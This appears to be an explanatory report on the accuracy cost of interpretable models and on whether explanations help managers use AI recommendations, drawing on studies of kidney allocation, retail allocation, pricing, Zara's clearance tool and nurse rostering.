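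Developers compare prediction methods on TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 datasets that ranks them by Elo, the rating system used in chess. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a method rated 400 points above another should beat it on about 91% of datasets. In the original *TabArena* (2025) results, tuned and combined versions of the boosted-tree method LightGBM scored 1,532, ahead of the foundation model TabPFNv2 at 1,414. On the 2026 scale, which sets the boosted-tree method XGBoost at 1,000 without tuning, *Seldon TFM family* (2026) rates the top three foundation models between 1,904 and 1,998. The field is moving fast, and TabPFNv2 has already dropped to about the middle of the 99 methods in the classification ranking in *TabAbax* (2026).

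A 900-point Elo lead means the higher-rated model should win almost every time, but it does not measure by how much. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found an average score of 0.854 for the foundation model TabPFN and 0.828 for XGBoost across 49 classification datasets, a difference of 0.026 (95% confidence interval 0.010 to 0.047). The advantage depends on the data. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 scored higher than XGBoost on small medical datasets (for example, 0.842 versus 0.828 on diabetes) but lower on two intensive-care databases (0.792 versus 0.819 and 0.759 versus 0.792).

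If good GAMs roughly match boosted trees, and foundation models beat boosted trees by two or three points on average, then choosing a GAM in 2026 may typically lose two or three points of accuracy on datasets that suit foundation models. This estimate is rough because it combines results from different datasets and measures. Many of the figures also come from the models' developers, and Billa and colleagues warn that comparisons published to introduce a new method can unintentionally favour it. This applies to new GAMs as well as new black boxes.

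To make foundation models easier to inspect, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, changed the last step of such a model so that every prediction is a weighted average of past outcomes. On 55 datasets, the modified model performed about as well as existing foundation models. An allocator could then see that a forecast of 50 jackets relied mostly on, say, four particular weeks last winter, and object if the store was closed for part of one of them. She still could not see why the model chose those weeks, because the steps that set the weights remain opaque.

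### A small loss of accuracy can be a larger loss in decisions

A difference of one percentage point can matter, depending on which mistakes it adds. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) measured this for donated kidneys in the United States, where nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered in 2023 were never transplanted.

Organisations normally offer a kidney to patients in order of priority. If many refuse it, the kidney deteriorates and may go to waste. Staff can instead offer it out of order, which is faster but skips patients higher on the list. The researchers trained models to predict whether someone would accept a kidney within the first 100 offers.

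They assigned a cost of 1 to keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the normal sequence and 0.5 to taking an easy one out of it. If p is the chance of acceptance within 100 offers, the expected costs are

keep in sequence: 1 − p

take out of sequence: 0.5 × p.

The losses are equal when p, the chance of early acceptance, is 2/3, so a kidney should stay in the sequence when p is above that.

The interpretable system combines a decision tree with a set of 80 rules drawn from a random forest. For example, a rule might keep a kidney in the sequence if it has a low risk score and good laboratory results. Each rule comes with a range for the chance of acceptance, and a model recommends an action only if the whole range lies on one side of two-thirds. If only one model makes a recommendation, the system follows it. If neither does, or the two disagree, the system passes the kidney on for review. In the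 test, XGBoost stood in for the human reviewer.

Readable rules made the decision for 93.5% of the 21,574 test kidneys. The whole system was right 80.2% of the time, compared with 81.5% for XGBoost alone. It therefore made 7% more mistakes, and its average decision cost was 9.1% higher. The cost difference was larger because most of the additional mistakes were of the type with the higher decision cost. The readable system wrongly kept 25.2% of hard-to-place kidneys in the sequence, against 22.3% for XGBoost, while the rates for the mistake with the lower decision cost were almost equal.

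| How the system reached its decision | Share of kidneys | Cost with XGBoost | Cost with readable rules | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models confident and in agreement | 79.4% | 0.108 | 0.114 | 4.8% |
| Only the decision tree confident | 7.8% | 0.224 | 0.287 | 28.0% |
| Only the rule set confident | 6.4% | 0.222 | 0.267 | 20.0% |
| Passed on for review | 6.5% | 0.202 | – | – |
| All kidneys | 100% | 0.131 | 0.143 | 9.1% |

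*Costs are averages per kidney. The researchers calculated the increases before rounding. The last row includes XGBoost's decisions on the kidneys passed on for review.*

About two-thirds of the additional cost comes from the 14.2% of kidneys for which only one model was confident. If the system also passed these to XGBoost, its cost would be only about 3% above XGBoost's, and readable rules would still decide nearly four-fifths of cases. A firm can likewise use a readable model for clear cases and a black box or an experienced employee for the rest. If it uses employees, it has to test how well they decide, because the kidney study did not test this.

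Both systems learned from past decisions, some of which may have been wrong. Doctors could check the 113 rules that settle cases far more easily than 21,574 separate recommendations, a benefit that the figures for lost accuracy leave out. In a trial, the researchers had a language model compare the rules with medical research. It suggested keeping 62, referring 43 to doctors and reconsidering eight. Six of the eight send kidneys with signs of acute injury out of sequence, although recent studies suggest that such kidneys can do well after transplant. Doctors have not yet confirmed these suggestions. If the suggestions are right, some decisions that the test counted as correct were mistakes in past practice, and a black box would repeat them without anyone noticing.

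### Why images and text are different

The small losses described so far depend on inputs that mean something on their own. A week's sales figure has the same meaning in every row of a table, so a model can give it a curve or a rule. But a pixel in a photograph may show a sleeve instead of a zip if the camera moves slightly. Words in a review also change meaning with context: "warm" is praise in "warm jacket" and a complaint in "too warm to wear". A model has to combine many pixels or words to get useful information, and neural networks learn these combinations from large numbers of examples.

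INSEAD Knowledge accepts that a black box may sometimes be the only feasible option for tasks such as facial recognition, medical imaging and generating text. Rudin agrees that deep learning greatly improves image recognition, but argues that developers can build some forms of interpretability into these models without losing accuracy, for example by having the model compare a new image with known cases.

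She also warns that a high test score on images can be misleading. One neural network for reading X-rays had learned to use the word "portable", which identified the type of machine on some images. The word improved accuracy on the hospital's own images but had nothing to do with disease, so the model could become much less accurate once the hospital bought new equipment.

A firm can sometimes limit the black box to the part of the task that needs it. The retailer could use a neural network to rate customer reviews for complaints about sizing, then feed that rating into an interpretable model that forecasts sales. The allocator would see how much the complaints had lowered this week's forecast, and if the rating looked wrong, she could read the reviews herself.

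## How can a recommendation from an optimiser be explained, and at what cost?

An optimiser is software that searches possible plans for the one that scores best on an objective, such as profit, within limits such as available stock. A firm can explain the result by showing managers the costs and limits behind it and what a different plan would cost. It can also restrict the optimiser to rules short enough to read, which usually makes its plans somewhat worse.

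### Where the extra seven jackets come from

A feature attribution can divide the forecast of 50 jackets among the promotion, the holiday and recent sales, but it can't account for the extra seven in the recommendation to ship 57.

Suppose demand follows a bell curve (normal distribution) with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so it falls between 40 and 60 in about two weeks out of three. A lost sale costs $30 in margin, instead of the $40 used earlier, and a leftover jacket costs $10. If the allocator has already packed 50 jackets, a 51st has about a 50% chance of selling. On average, it saves $15 in lost margin and costs $5 in leftovers, a net gain of $10.

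Each further jacket is less likely to sell. If p is the chance that it stays on the shelf, it stops being worth sending when

30 × (1 − p) = 10 × p, or p = 30 / (30 + 10) = 0.75.

The best shipment is therefore the quantity that demand has a 75% chance of not exceeding. On a bell curve this lies 0.674 standard deviations above the average, so the calculation is

50 + 0.674 × 10 = 56.7, or about 57 jackets.

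If the two costs were swapped, the best shipment would be 43. A store with the same forecast but a standard deviation of 20 should get about 63. An explanation of the forecast of 50 could be the same in all these cases.

The allocator may have reason to dispute the costs. For example, she may know that half the customers who can't find a jacket buy a coat with the same margin. A lost jacket sale then costs the store only $15 on average, and the best shipment falls to about 53.

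### What to show about an optimised plan

The software can most easily show the manager what her preferred plan would cost, because it has to score plans anyway.

| Shipment | Expected lost sales | Expected leftovers | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.0 | 4.0 | $160 |
| 53 | 2.7 | 5.7 | $137 |
| 57 | 1.4 | 8.4 | $127 |
| 60 | 0.8 | 10.8 | $133 |

An allocator who wants to send 53 jackets can see that this adds only about $10 to the expected cost, so even a modest reason would justify overriding the recommendation. Sending 50 adds more than $30, so she would need a stronger reason.

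Goerigk and Hartisch (2022), in *A Framework for Inherently Interpretable Optimization Models*, point out that comparing a recommendation with an alternative only helps someone who already has an alternative in mind. An alternative is easy to think of when the decision is a single number, but a planner looking at a monthly roster may feel that something is wrong without being able to propose a better roster.

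A counterfactual explanation gives the change in the optimiser's assumptions that would make an alternative plan the best one. For 53 jackets to be the best plan, each leftover jacket would have to cost about $18.50 instead of $10. The allocator is well placed to judge whether storing and marking down a jacket costs that much.

Limits on the plan also need explaining. Suppose two stores each have an ideal shipment of 57 jackets, but the warehouse has only 100, so the optimiser sends 50 to each. The stock limit is binding, meaning that it rules out a better plan. An allocator who isn't told this might conclude that the software had stopped allowing for uncertain demand. A van with room for 120 jackets is also a limit, but it isn't binding, because a bigger van wouldn't change the plan.

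The shadow price of a limit is the gain from relaxing it by one unit. One more jacket in the warehouse would give one of the stores a 51st, so the shadow price of warehouse stock is the $10 calculated above. If the supplier charges an extra $6 a jacket for rush delivery, the retailer should order at least one more. The shadow price of van space is zero.

Shadow prices hold only for small changes. Another 14 jackets would bring both stores up to 57 and save about $65 in total, far less than 14 × $10, because each extra jacket saves less than the one before. For an all-or-nothing choice, such as whether to hire a second van, the planner should run the optimiser again with the change and compare the totals.

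Optimisation software has long been able to produce this kind of analysis. Goerigk and Hartisch observe that it usually comes in mathematical language that only experts can follow, and that these experts tend to trust the software already. A statement such as "One more jacket would save about $10" would help an allocator more than a table of shadow prices.

### Restricting the optimiser to simple rules

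Even if a planner can explain each plan, the plans may change completely from one day to the next. Goerigk and Hartisch describe a planner who can't tell the workers why today's production plan differs from yesterday's. They propose that the software choose a small set of plans and a short decision tree that shows when to use each.

The test used routes through a road network. A score of 0% means doing no better than always taking the route that is best on average, and 100% means taking the best route for every traffic condition. On simulated roads, using a tree to choose among four routes scored about three points lower than choosing freely among four. The free-choice method was limited to the computing time the tree method needed, which may have made the difference look smaller.

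On real traffic data from Chicago, a tree with four routes scored only 17.6%. Rules based only on the day of the week and the time of day, such as "before 7am, take route A", are the easiest to remember, but with them the score fell to 2.7%. Better rules used the current speed on particular roads, often those along Lake Michigan.

Goerigk and Hartisch conclude that interpretability can reduce performance very little. This is true of the simulated comparison, in which both methods had four routes. The Chicago result compares four routes with unlimited choice, so it combines the loss from having so few routes with any loss from using a tree to choose among them. A delivery firm also can't work out from the scores how many minutes it would lose.

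Later work makes the rules less rigid. In *Feature-Based Interpretable Surrogates for Optimization* (2024), the tree prescribes only certain features of a plan, and the rest can vary. A dispatcher's rule might specify the lakeshore road but not the side streets. The researchers report that this flexibility leads to better solutions. *Sparse Linear Surrogates for Interpretable Budget Allocation* (2026) replaces the tree with a short weighted sum that can also serve as a written policy guideline. In a simple example, the rule depends only on the share of production that machine failures have disrupted.

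### Short pricing trees

Simple rules suit pricing, and sometimes a firm has little choice but to use them. Airlines, for example, have to file their fare rules with a company that distributes them to ticket sellers, so setting a separate price for every possible booking is impractical.

Biggs, Sun and Ettl (2020), in *Model Distillation for Revenue Optimization*, train a black-box model to estimate the chance of a sale at each price. They then grow a decision tree that divides sales into groups with one price each, choosing each split to maximise the revenue the black box predicts.

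Training the tree to copy the black box's prices would be simpler, but it can greatly reduce revenue. Suppose half the customers will pay at most $2 for strawberries and half at most $3. The ideal prices are $2 and $3. If a tree has to put everyone in one group, the closest single price to both is $2.50, which loses the first half of the customers and earns an average of $1.25 per customer. A price of $2 would keep all the customers and earn $2 from each.

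In one set of simulations, trees with about five prices earned an average of 3.37 per customer. The black box's individual prices earned 3.39, a difference within the margin of error. The best possible prices would have earned 3.49, so the black box's errors lost more revenue than the tree's simplicity did. In a harder simulation with 20 inputs, the trees earned on average 27% less than the best possible revenue, although part of that loss may also come from the black box's errors.

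Biggs and colleagues also prove a limit on the loss. Some tree of depth k earns within

2^(1 − k/d) × L × √d + 2K

of the best possible revenue, where d is the number of inputs, L is how sharply revenue can change with them, and K is the largest error in the black box's estimates. The first term halves only when the tree gains d levels. With six inputs, a tree with eight prices would have to grow to 512 to halve it. The guarantee is therefore weak for short trees with many inputs, though the actual loss may be much smaller.

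The same researchers tried their trees on grocery data and predicted 67% more revenue from strawberries than under the shop's existing prices. They used a second model, trained on separate data from the same shop, to estimate what people would have bought at the new prices. No shoppers saw those prices, so the result only justifies running a trial.

*Counterfactual Optimal Action Trees (COAT)* (Drissi, Ettl and colleagues, 2026) reports an airline's 17-week test of readable rules for pricing premium seats. Upsell revenue per booking was 6.9% higher than in a combination of markets outside the pilot, weighted to match the pilot markets' earlier results. The airline expects another $50–150 million a year from using the rules in all eligible domestic markets. The 6.9% gain was not measured against black-box prices, so it shows that readable rules can make money but not how much more a black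 box would have made.

### What a one-sentence policy costs

Zhang (2025), in *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting*, measures that difference for a policy short enough for a shop assistant to say aloud. A retailer had mailed a $10 discount to a random selection from 176,961 households. Because the selection was random, Zhang could estimate the profit from other ways of choosing recipients.

The best policy with three conditions targets customers who spent heavily at Christmas but not in spring, and customers who spent little during the previous year's holiday promotion. Its estimated profit per customer was 23 cents (7.5%) lower than that of the best black-box policy, but 38 cents (16%) higher than that of mailing everyone. It therefore achieved about three-fifths of the black-box policy's 61-cent gain over mailing everyone.

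Zhang also found that optimising the sentence directly on the data was more profitable than simplifying the black box's choices into a sentence. This agrees with the strawberry example. The tree built by Biggs and colleagues uses a black box's estimates of demand at prices the shop didn't charge, but doesn't copy the black box's decisions. Zhang didn't need such estimates because the random mailing had already provided data for comparing the options.

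Zhang treats the 7.5% loss as the cost of complying with a "right to explanation" under the GDPR. But a $10 discount is unlikely to affect anyone significantly enough for that right to apply. A retailer would more plausibly accept the loss to avoid disputes with customers at the till.

The losses in these studies vary widely, partly because the researchers use different benchmarks.

| Task | Interpretable policy | Benchmark | Loss |
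|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated pricing, Biggs and colleagues | Tree with about five prices | Black-box prices | 0.6% of revenue, within the margin of error |
| Simulated pricing, Biggs and colleagues | Tree with about five prices | Best possible prices | 3.4% of revenue |
| Mailed discount, Zhang | One sentence | Best black-box policy | 7.5% of profit |
| Kidney offers, Pollack and colleagues | Readable rules for 93.5% of cases | Boosted trees | 9.1% higher decision cost |
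| Chicago routes, Goerigk and Hartisch | Four routes and a short tree | Best route for every traffic condition | 82% of the possible improvement |

The most useful benchmark for a firm is the best system it could actually run. No retailer, for example, can charge the best possible prices, because nobody knows what they are.

### Why Zara's managers overrode its prices

The fashion chain Zara gave its managers much of the information described above, and they still often overrode the software. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) studies Zara's tool for clearance sales, which forecasts demand and recommends the prices that should bring in the most revenue. Each country's manager could change any price, and the tool would then recalculate its revenue forecast.

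In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the tool raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. By the winter sales of 2010, Zara was using it much more widely. Managers followed 61.0% of its recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores, and 46.4% where franchises ran them. When managers departed from a recommendation, they usually set a lower price. The median recommendation was to leave the price unchanged, while the median decision was to cut it by about 20%.

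Before they had the tool, managers worked from a weekly report showing how long the remaining stock would last. They cut the price if the stock would outlast the sale. They also liked to merge price categories so they had fewer prices to set. Both habits can reduce revenue. If a store has 100 jackets left and could sell 70 at $40 or all 100 at $25, it earns $2,800 by leaving 30 unsold and $2,500 by selling them all.

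Managers seem to have kept their old habits. They were about one percentage point more likely to override the recommended price for each additional week that the stock would last. An additional price category in a product group made an override 2.6 points more likely in the countries Zara ran itself but 1.5 points less likely in the franchises, where managers may have let the software handle the harder cases. Zara paid managers in proportion to revenue, so their pay gave them no reason to clear stock for its own sake.

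De Bock and colleagues want a planning tool's output to agree with experts' intuition so that people trust it. But at Zara, the managers' intuition was the problem, and a tool that matched it would have recommended the price cuts they were already making.

In summer 2011 Zara added a revenue score to the screen, which showed clearance revenue to date as a percentage of what the initial stock would have earned at full price. This had no significant effect on how often managers followed the tool. In summer 2012 it added the manager's own score from the same week a year earlier. A score of 45 is hard to interpret by itself, but a manager who had 41 at this point last year can tell that she is doing better.

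After the second change, the share of recommendations that franchise managers followed rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers of Zara's own countries. The share rose most, by 15.3 points, among managers who had followed the fewest recommendations, and fell by 4.7 points among those who had followed the most. Some of this difference would probably have appeared without the change, since unusually high and low figures tend to move back towards the average.

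The average effect is also uncertain, because Zara changed the screen for everyone at once and the comparison group had helped to design the changes. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca call the results preliminary. Revenue scores improved between 2010 and 2013, but other things changed in those years too. Managers still followed fewer than 70% of the recommendations on average.

IESE Business School's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023) draws broad advice from the study: explain the tool's logic, compare the forecasts for different actions, and limit the number of choices. But managers often overrode Zara's tool even though it already recalculated its forecast for the manager's own price, and neither change to the screen explained why the tool recommended a particular price. The evidence better supports the narrower lesson that a new measure needs a familiar reference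 point.

### Explaining changes to a nurses' roster

In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested reasons for individual recommendations. Their prototype forecasts how much care a hospital ward will need and how many staff will be absent. It gives a roster penalty points for having too many or too few nurses on a shift and for breaking working-time rules, then looks for single changes that reduce the total. For example, it might suggest giving a nurse the day off if her shift has too many staff.

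The explanation names the penalty that the change reduces most, such as "reduction of overstaffing". The planner learns which part of the objective improves, but not by how much or whether another part gets worse.

Sixteen hospital staff, 12 of them ward managers or their assistants, used the prototype with and without explanations, in random order. Each version offered six changes to accept or decline.

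| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Changes accepted, out of six | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Confidence in the decision, out of seven | 5.69 | 5.75 |
| Share of viewing time on the advice (median) | 18.8% | 23.7% |
| Share of viewing time on the roster (median) | 71.2% | 63.5% |

The differences in acceptance and confidence were not statistically significant, but the shifts in attention were. Most participants who engaged with the explanations called them useful. Rollwagen and colleagues suspect that people treated them as reassurance and checked the roster less. That would be a problem, because the roster is where a planner could spot a mistake. But the explanations also added text to read, which would raise the share of time spent on the advice even if people checked the roster just as carefully. With only 16 participants, the study may also have been too small to detect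 a moderate effect on acceptance. It did not measure whether the accepted changes were good.

Participants had much more trouble with the forecasts' uncertainty, which appeared on the screen as a shaded band around a line. Many of them, when asked for the most uncertain day, picked the day when the band was highest instead of widest, even after reading a note on how to interpret the band. Average confidence fell from 5.00 without the band to 3.94 with it.

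A retailer faces the same difficulty, because an allocator has to understand the spread of demand to see why the software adds seven jackets. The retailer could leave out the band and tell her that the store will need more than 57 jackets about one week in four.

Several participants also wanted the software to take account of colleagues' wishes, which planners currently weigh themselves. Explaining the existing penalties cannot make up for an objective that leaves these wishes out. But a planner who can see the full list of penalties will know that the wishes are missing and that she still has to weigh them herself.

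## Do explanations lead managers to better decisions?

On average, people who see an AI system's recommendation with an explanation decide about as well as people who see only the recommendation, but the results vary widely. Explanations sharply reduced errors in a factory inspection task, while allocators at Tapestry did worse with a model they could interpret than with one they couldn't.

### The average effect

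A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. These may use different measures, such as the number of correct diagnoses or the size of errors in dollars, so researchers first convert the results to a common scale. They often use Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. If accuracy on a task has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.2 means the groups' average accuracy differs by two percentage points.

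*Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of the field, describes a meta-analysis of 44 studies from nine papers. People did better with explained recommendations than without AI, but not significantly better than with unexplained recommendations. Only the second comparison measures what the explanation adds. If allocators choose the right quantity 60% of the time alone and 70% of the time with a recommendation, explained or not, the whole gain comes from the recommendation. A retailer should therefore be wary of a vendor that compares its explained system only with unaided staff.

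*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together.

| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
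| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, where people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

People did considerably better with AI advice than without it, but on average, the better of the two working alone, person or AI, would have done better still. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the last two rows with two tasks tested in the same way. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was right 73% of the time by itself. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was again right 73% of the time by itself. The researchers think the results probably differ because people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to ignore it.

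Neither explanations nor displays of the system's confidence made a significant difference to either comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers shift their attention away from these features. This seems premature, because the analysis compares results across experiments that also differed in their tasks, participants and systems. Vaccaro and colleagues themselves suspect that the effect of an explanation depends on the type of AI, but they had too few studies to test this. The average effect would also be small if explanations improved decisions in some tasks and worsened them in others.

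Single experiments often can't answer the question either. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people received advice from an AI that was right 58% of the time. Without explanations, they beat the AI by 4.5 to 12.7 percentage points (99% confidence interval). With feature-based explanations the range was 2.3 to 12.1 points, and with example-based explanations it was 1.6 to 12.4. The ranges overlap so much that the explanations could have helped a little, harmed a little or done nothing.

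### Why did Tapestry's allocators reject the model they could read?

In Tapestry's experiment, allocators made their normal decisions in a working business. Some recommendations from both the three-week average and the machine-learning model conflicted with the allocators' first judgement, but the allocators overrode the readable average more often. According to Brown, where the two models performed similarly, these overrides led to more frequent stockouts, fewer items sold and lower revenue.

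To find out why, DeStefano and colleagues held 31 interviews with 14 employees (ten allocators, two managers and two algorithm developers). They concluded that part of the answer was "overconfident troubleshooting", in which people reject a readable model's recommendation because they overestimate how well they understand a complicated process. Allocators often made up a story connecting the model's inputs to its output, found a fault in the story, and changed the recommended quantity.

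The jacket forecast from the first section shows how this can happen. The three-week average gives last week's 54 sales half the weight and comes to 50. The allocator remembers that last week was unusually cold, decides that the cold inflated the forecast, and ships 44. She understands the formula, but she doesn't know whether next week will be cold too, or whether the weather had much to do with the 54 sales. If the forecast had come from a model of several hundred decision trees, she would have had no such explanation for it and might have shipped the recommended quantity.

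The other part of the explanation is what DeStefano and colleagues call "social proofing", in which people who are unsure what to do often copy others who seem to know more. Tapestry's allocators were readier to accept the machine-learning model's recommendations because they knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test it. The researchers attribute the result to the combination of this involvement and a model whose workings allocators could not examine.

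The experiment can't separate the two, because the models differed in several ways at once.

| | Three-week average | Machine-learning model |
|---|---|---|
| Allocators can read it | Yes | No |
| Sales history used | 3 weeks | 16 weeks |
| Accounts for promotions and holidays | No | Yes |
| Allocators' colleagues helped develop it | No | Yes |

Any of these differences could have affected how often allocators accepted the recommendations. For example, an allocator who knows a holiday is coming has more reason to depart from an average that ignores holidays than from a model that includes them. Similar overall performance doesn't rule this out, since two models can be equally accurate on average but go wrong in different weeks.

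If allocators had mainly been correcting for holidays, though, their overrides should have improved sales, but sales fell. Some allocators may still have had a good reason to change the number and then changed it too much. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that the overrides did harm, but much weaker evidence that allocators made them because they could read the model. A cleaner test would give all allocators the same machine-learning model and the same information about who built it, and show an explanation to half of them.

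Brown's account gives the direction of the effects on stockouts and sales but not their size, so another retailer can't use it to estimate how much performance it would give up by using a readable model. DeStefano and colleagues also limit their claim to decisions that people find highly uncertain. Allocators might behave differently when a product's sales are steady.

Harmful overrides have also been seen at other firms, though this evidence doesn't compare readable and unreadable models. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues studied people who intervened in a firm's algorithmic prices and found that the interventions can reduce profits. The quality of the interventions varied widely, and the most harmful were those that already looked poor on the information available beforehand. A firm could therefore ask for a second opinion on only the overrides that look worst. Reluctance to accept such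 recommendations is called "algorithmic aversion", and MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?* uses Tapestry as its example. The term doesn't explain why people are reluctant, which a firm needs to know if it wants fewer bad overrides.

### A factory where explanations worked

*Explainable AI improves task performance* (Senoner and others, *Scientific Reports*, 2024) provides evidence to the contrary. It reports two experiments with specialists. In one, factory workers made 9,600 assessments of whether electronic products had defects. In the other, radiologists made 5,650 assessments of chest X-rays for lung lesions. Some participants saw only the AI's assessment, while others also saw a heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced that assessment.

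The specialists with heatmaps did better in both experiments. In the factory, the median error rate with heatmaps was one-fifth of the rate with the black-box AI.

The main difference from Tapestry seems to be that factory workers could use the explanation to check the AI's judgement. A worker who sees a coloured patch over one corner of a product can inspect that corner in a few seconds. If there is a scratch, the AI was right, and if there is only a speck of dust, she can overrule it. An allocator who learns that last week's sales had half the weight in a forecast has nothing comparable to inspect, because the demand she is predicting doesn't exist yet.

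Other differences may also have mattered. The factory experiment kept the AI the same and varied only the heatmap, a post-hoc explanation of a black box, whereas Tapestry compared two models. This makes the factory experiment a better test of explanation. But a heatmap shows workers where to look as well as what influenced the AI. A plain arrow pointing at the suspected defect might have worked just as well, even though it wouldn't explain the model. This hardly matters to a manufacturer, but it means the result can't show that workers understood the AI.

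*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review of 68 user studies, found that heatmaps on images can improve people's performance but often have no effect or make it worse. When people had to judge the image itself, heatmaps usually helped only when the AI was right. This makes sense for inspection, where a heatmap can lead a worker to a scratch that the AI has found but will highlight somewhere else if the AI missed it.

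An allocator can check some of the reasons for a forecast in the same way. If the software attributes a low jacket forecast to three days without sales, she can look up whether the shelf was empty on those days. This helps her tell whether the forecast is based on a wrong estimate of last week's demand, even though she can't yet know what next week's will be.

### When explanations make bad advice easier to accept

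An allocator can err by overriding a good recommendation or by accepting a wrong one without examining it properly because it came from a machine. The second error is called automation bias. A company that tracks only how often staff follow the system can't tell whether an explanation has reduced overconfident troubleshooting or increased automation bias, because either change raises the acceptance rate.

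Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, published in June 2026, count the two effects separately. A good switch is a decision in which someone starts with a wrong answer and moves to the AI's right one. In a bad switch, someone abandons a right answer for the AI's wrong one. If people change their answers only to follow the AI, then

accuracy with advice = accuracy alone + (good switches − bad switches) / number of decisions.

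An explanation improves decisions only if it adds more switches of the first kind than of the second, or prevents more of the second than of the first.

The researchers recruited 200 people online and asked each to judge whether 12 used cars were worth more than $15,000. About half saw a SHAP explanation with the AI's answer. The AI had been right 98% of the time in testing, but the researchers altered some of the cars' data so that it would be right only half the time.

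Across both groups, participants made an average of 0.60 good switches and 1.00 bad ones in 12 decisions, so the advice left them worse off by about 0.4 of a decision. This is unsurprising because the AI was no better than a coin toss, and a firm would be unlikely to keep such a system. The correlations in the paper imply that participants with explanations made about 0.08 more good switches and 0.29 more bad ones than those without. Both differences are small enough to have arisen by chance in a sample of 200.

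Matschak and colleagues nevertheless draw a stronger conclusion, that explanations have competing effects on the use of bad advice. They base this on how transparent participants felt the system was. Participants who found it more transparent also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes went with more bad switches. The combined strength of these two indirect links was 0.428. Perceived transparency was also directly linked to fewer bad switches (−0.255), as one would expect if some people used what they understood to spot errors. The indirect and direct links add up to 0.173.

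The total for good switches was almost the same, at 0.174. The simplest reading is that people who felt they understood the system followed it more, whether it was right or wrong. The paper emphasizes the harm more because it could trace the routes statistically only for bad switches. The researchers could randomly assign explanations but not trust, and they collected the ratings in a survey after the task, so following the AI may have raised the ratings rather than the other way around. Someone who has just followed the AI on several cars may say she trusted it to make sense of her choices.

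Seeing how a model works can also make people worse at noticing its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants predicted apartment prices with a model's help. The models made identical predictions but used either two inputs or eight, and the screen either showed or hid their inner workings. This design avoids the problem at Tapestry, where the two models differed in ways other than transparency.

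Participants who saw the workings of the two-input model were better at predicting its output. But they did not follow its predictions more closely, and people who saw a model's workings were less able to detect and correct its large mistakes. The researchers attributed this to information overload. An allocator could likewise spend her time following the arithmetic and fail to notice that the store will be closed for half the week.

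People corrected the readable model too often at Tapestry and too little in the apartment experiments. The tasks were very different, and Tapestry's allocators had experience and opinions of their own, which online participants guessing apartment prices mostly lack. But in both cases, people who could follow the model's calculation were no better at telling when to correct it.

### A counterfactual that may have helped

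Process-monitoring software predicts how an unfinished case will end, such as whether a loan application will succeed. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (Chae, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested three kinds of explanation for such predictions. The 179 participants were students, researchers and online workers, and most had no experience with this kind of software. Each judged four loan applications, first with only the AI's prediction and then with an explanation added. The AI was right about two of the applications and wrong about the other two.

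The researchers told about half the participants that the AI was 96% accurate and the rest that it was 63% accurate, although the predictions were the same. The table shows the average number of correct decisions out of four before and after the explanation. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Explanation | Told 96% accurate | Told 63% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.14 → 2.21 | 2.13 → 2.45 |
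| If-then rules | 2.27 → 2.23 | 2.39 → 2.52 |
| Counterfactual | 1.70 → 1.85 | 2.39 → 2.84* |

With the two columns combined, counterfactuals raised the score by 0.31 of a decision, and the other explanations had no significant effect. Participants liked the counterfactuals least and the rules most. As with the German HR managers' dashboards, people's preferences were a poor guide to what helped them.

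The figures for the one group with a clear improvement are inconsistent, however. A participant who agrees with all four predictions gets two right, and one who agrees with three gets at most three right, so the average score can't exceed six minus the average number of agreements. The reported average of 3.48 agreements after the explanation allows a score of at most 2.52, but the reported score is 2.84. The agreement figures for before and after (3.16 and 3.48) may have been swapped, in which case the limit would be exactly 2.84. The group would then have improved by rejecting more wrong predictions, as an explanation should help people do. But until Chae and colleagues clear this up, the result is a weak basis for choosing counterfactuals.

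The study also had no group that reconsidered its decisions without seeing an explanation. Reconsidering alone might improve a score, although people who saw rules had the same chance to reconsider and barely improved. With about 30 people in each of the six groups and only four decisions per person, luck could also account for some of the differences. The researchers had added applicant details such as income and credit score to a Dutch lender's records, generating half of the values at random, so an experienced loan officer would have found some of the explanations meaningless.

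What people heard about the AI's accuracy also seems to have affected their decisions. Before they saw any explanation, those who thought it was 96% accurate made, on average, about 0.25 fewer correct decisions than those who thought it was 63% accurate. Chae and colleagues suspect that the higher figure made people less critical. If so, a firm that advertises a system's accuracy to its own staff may undo some of the benefit of explaining the system.

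### Would managers read the explanation?

In most of these experiments, the explanation appeared on the screen automatically. At work, a manager often has to click to see it, and may not bother. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* describes two experiments by the economist Alex Chan on when people choose to look at explanations.

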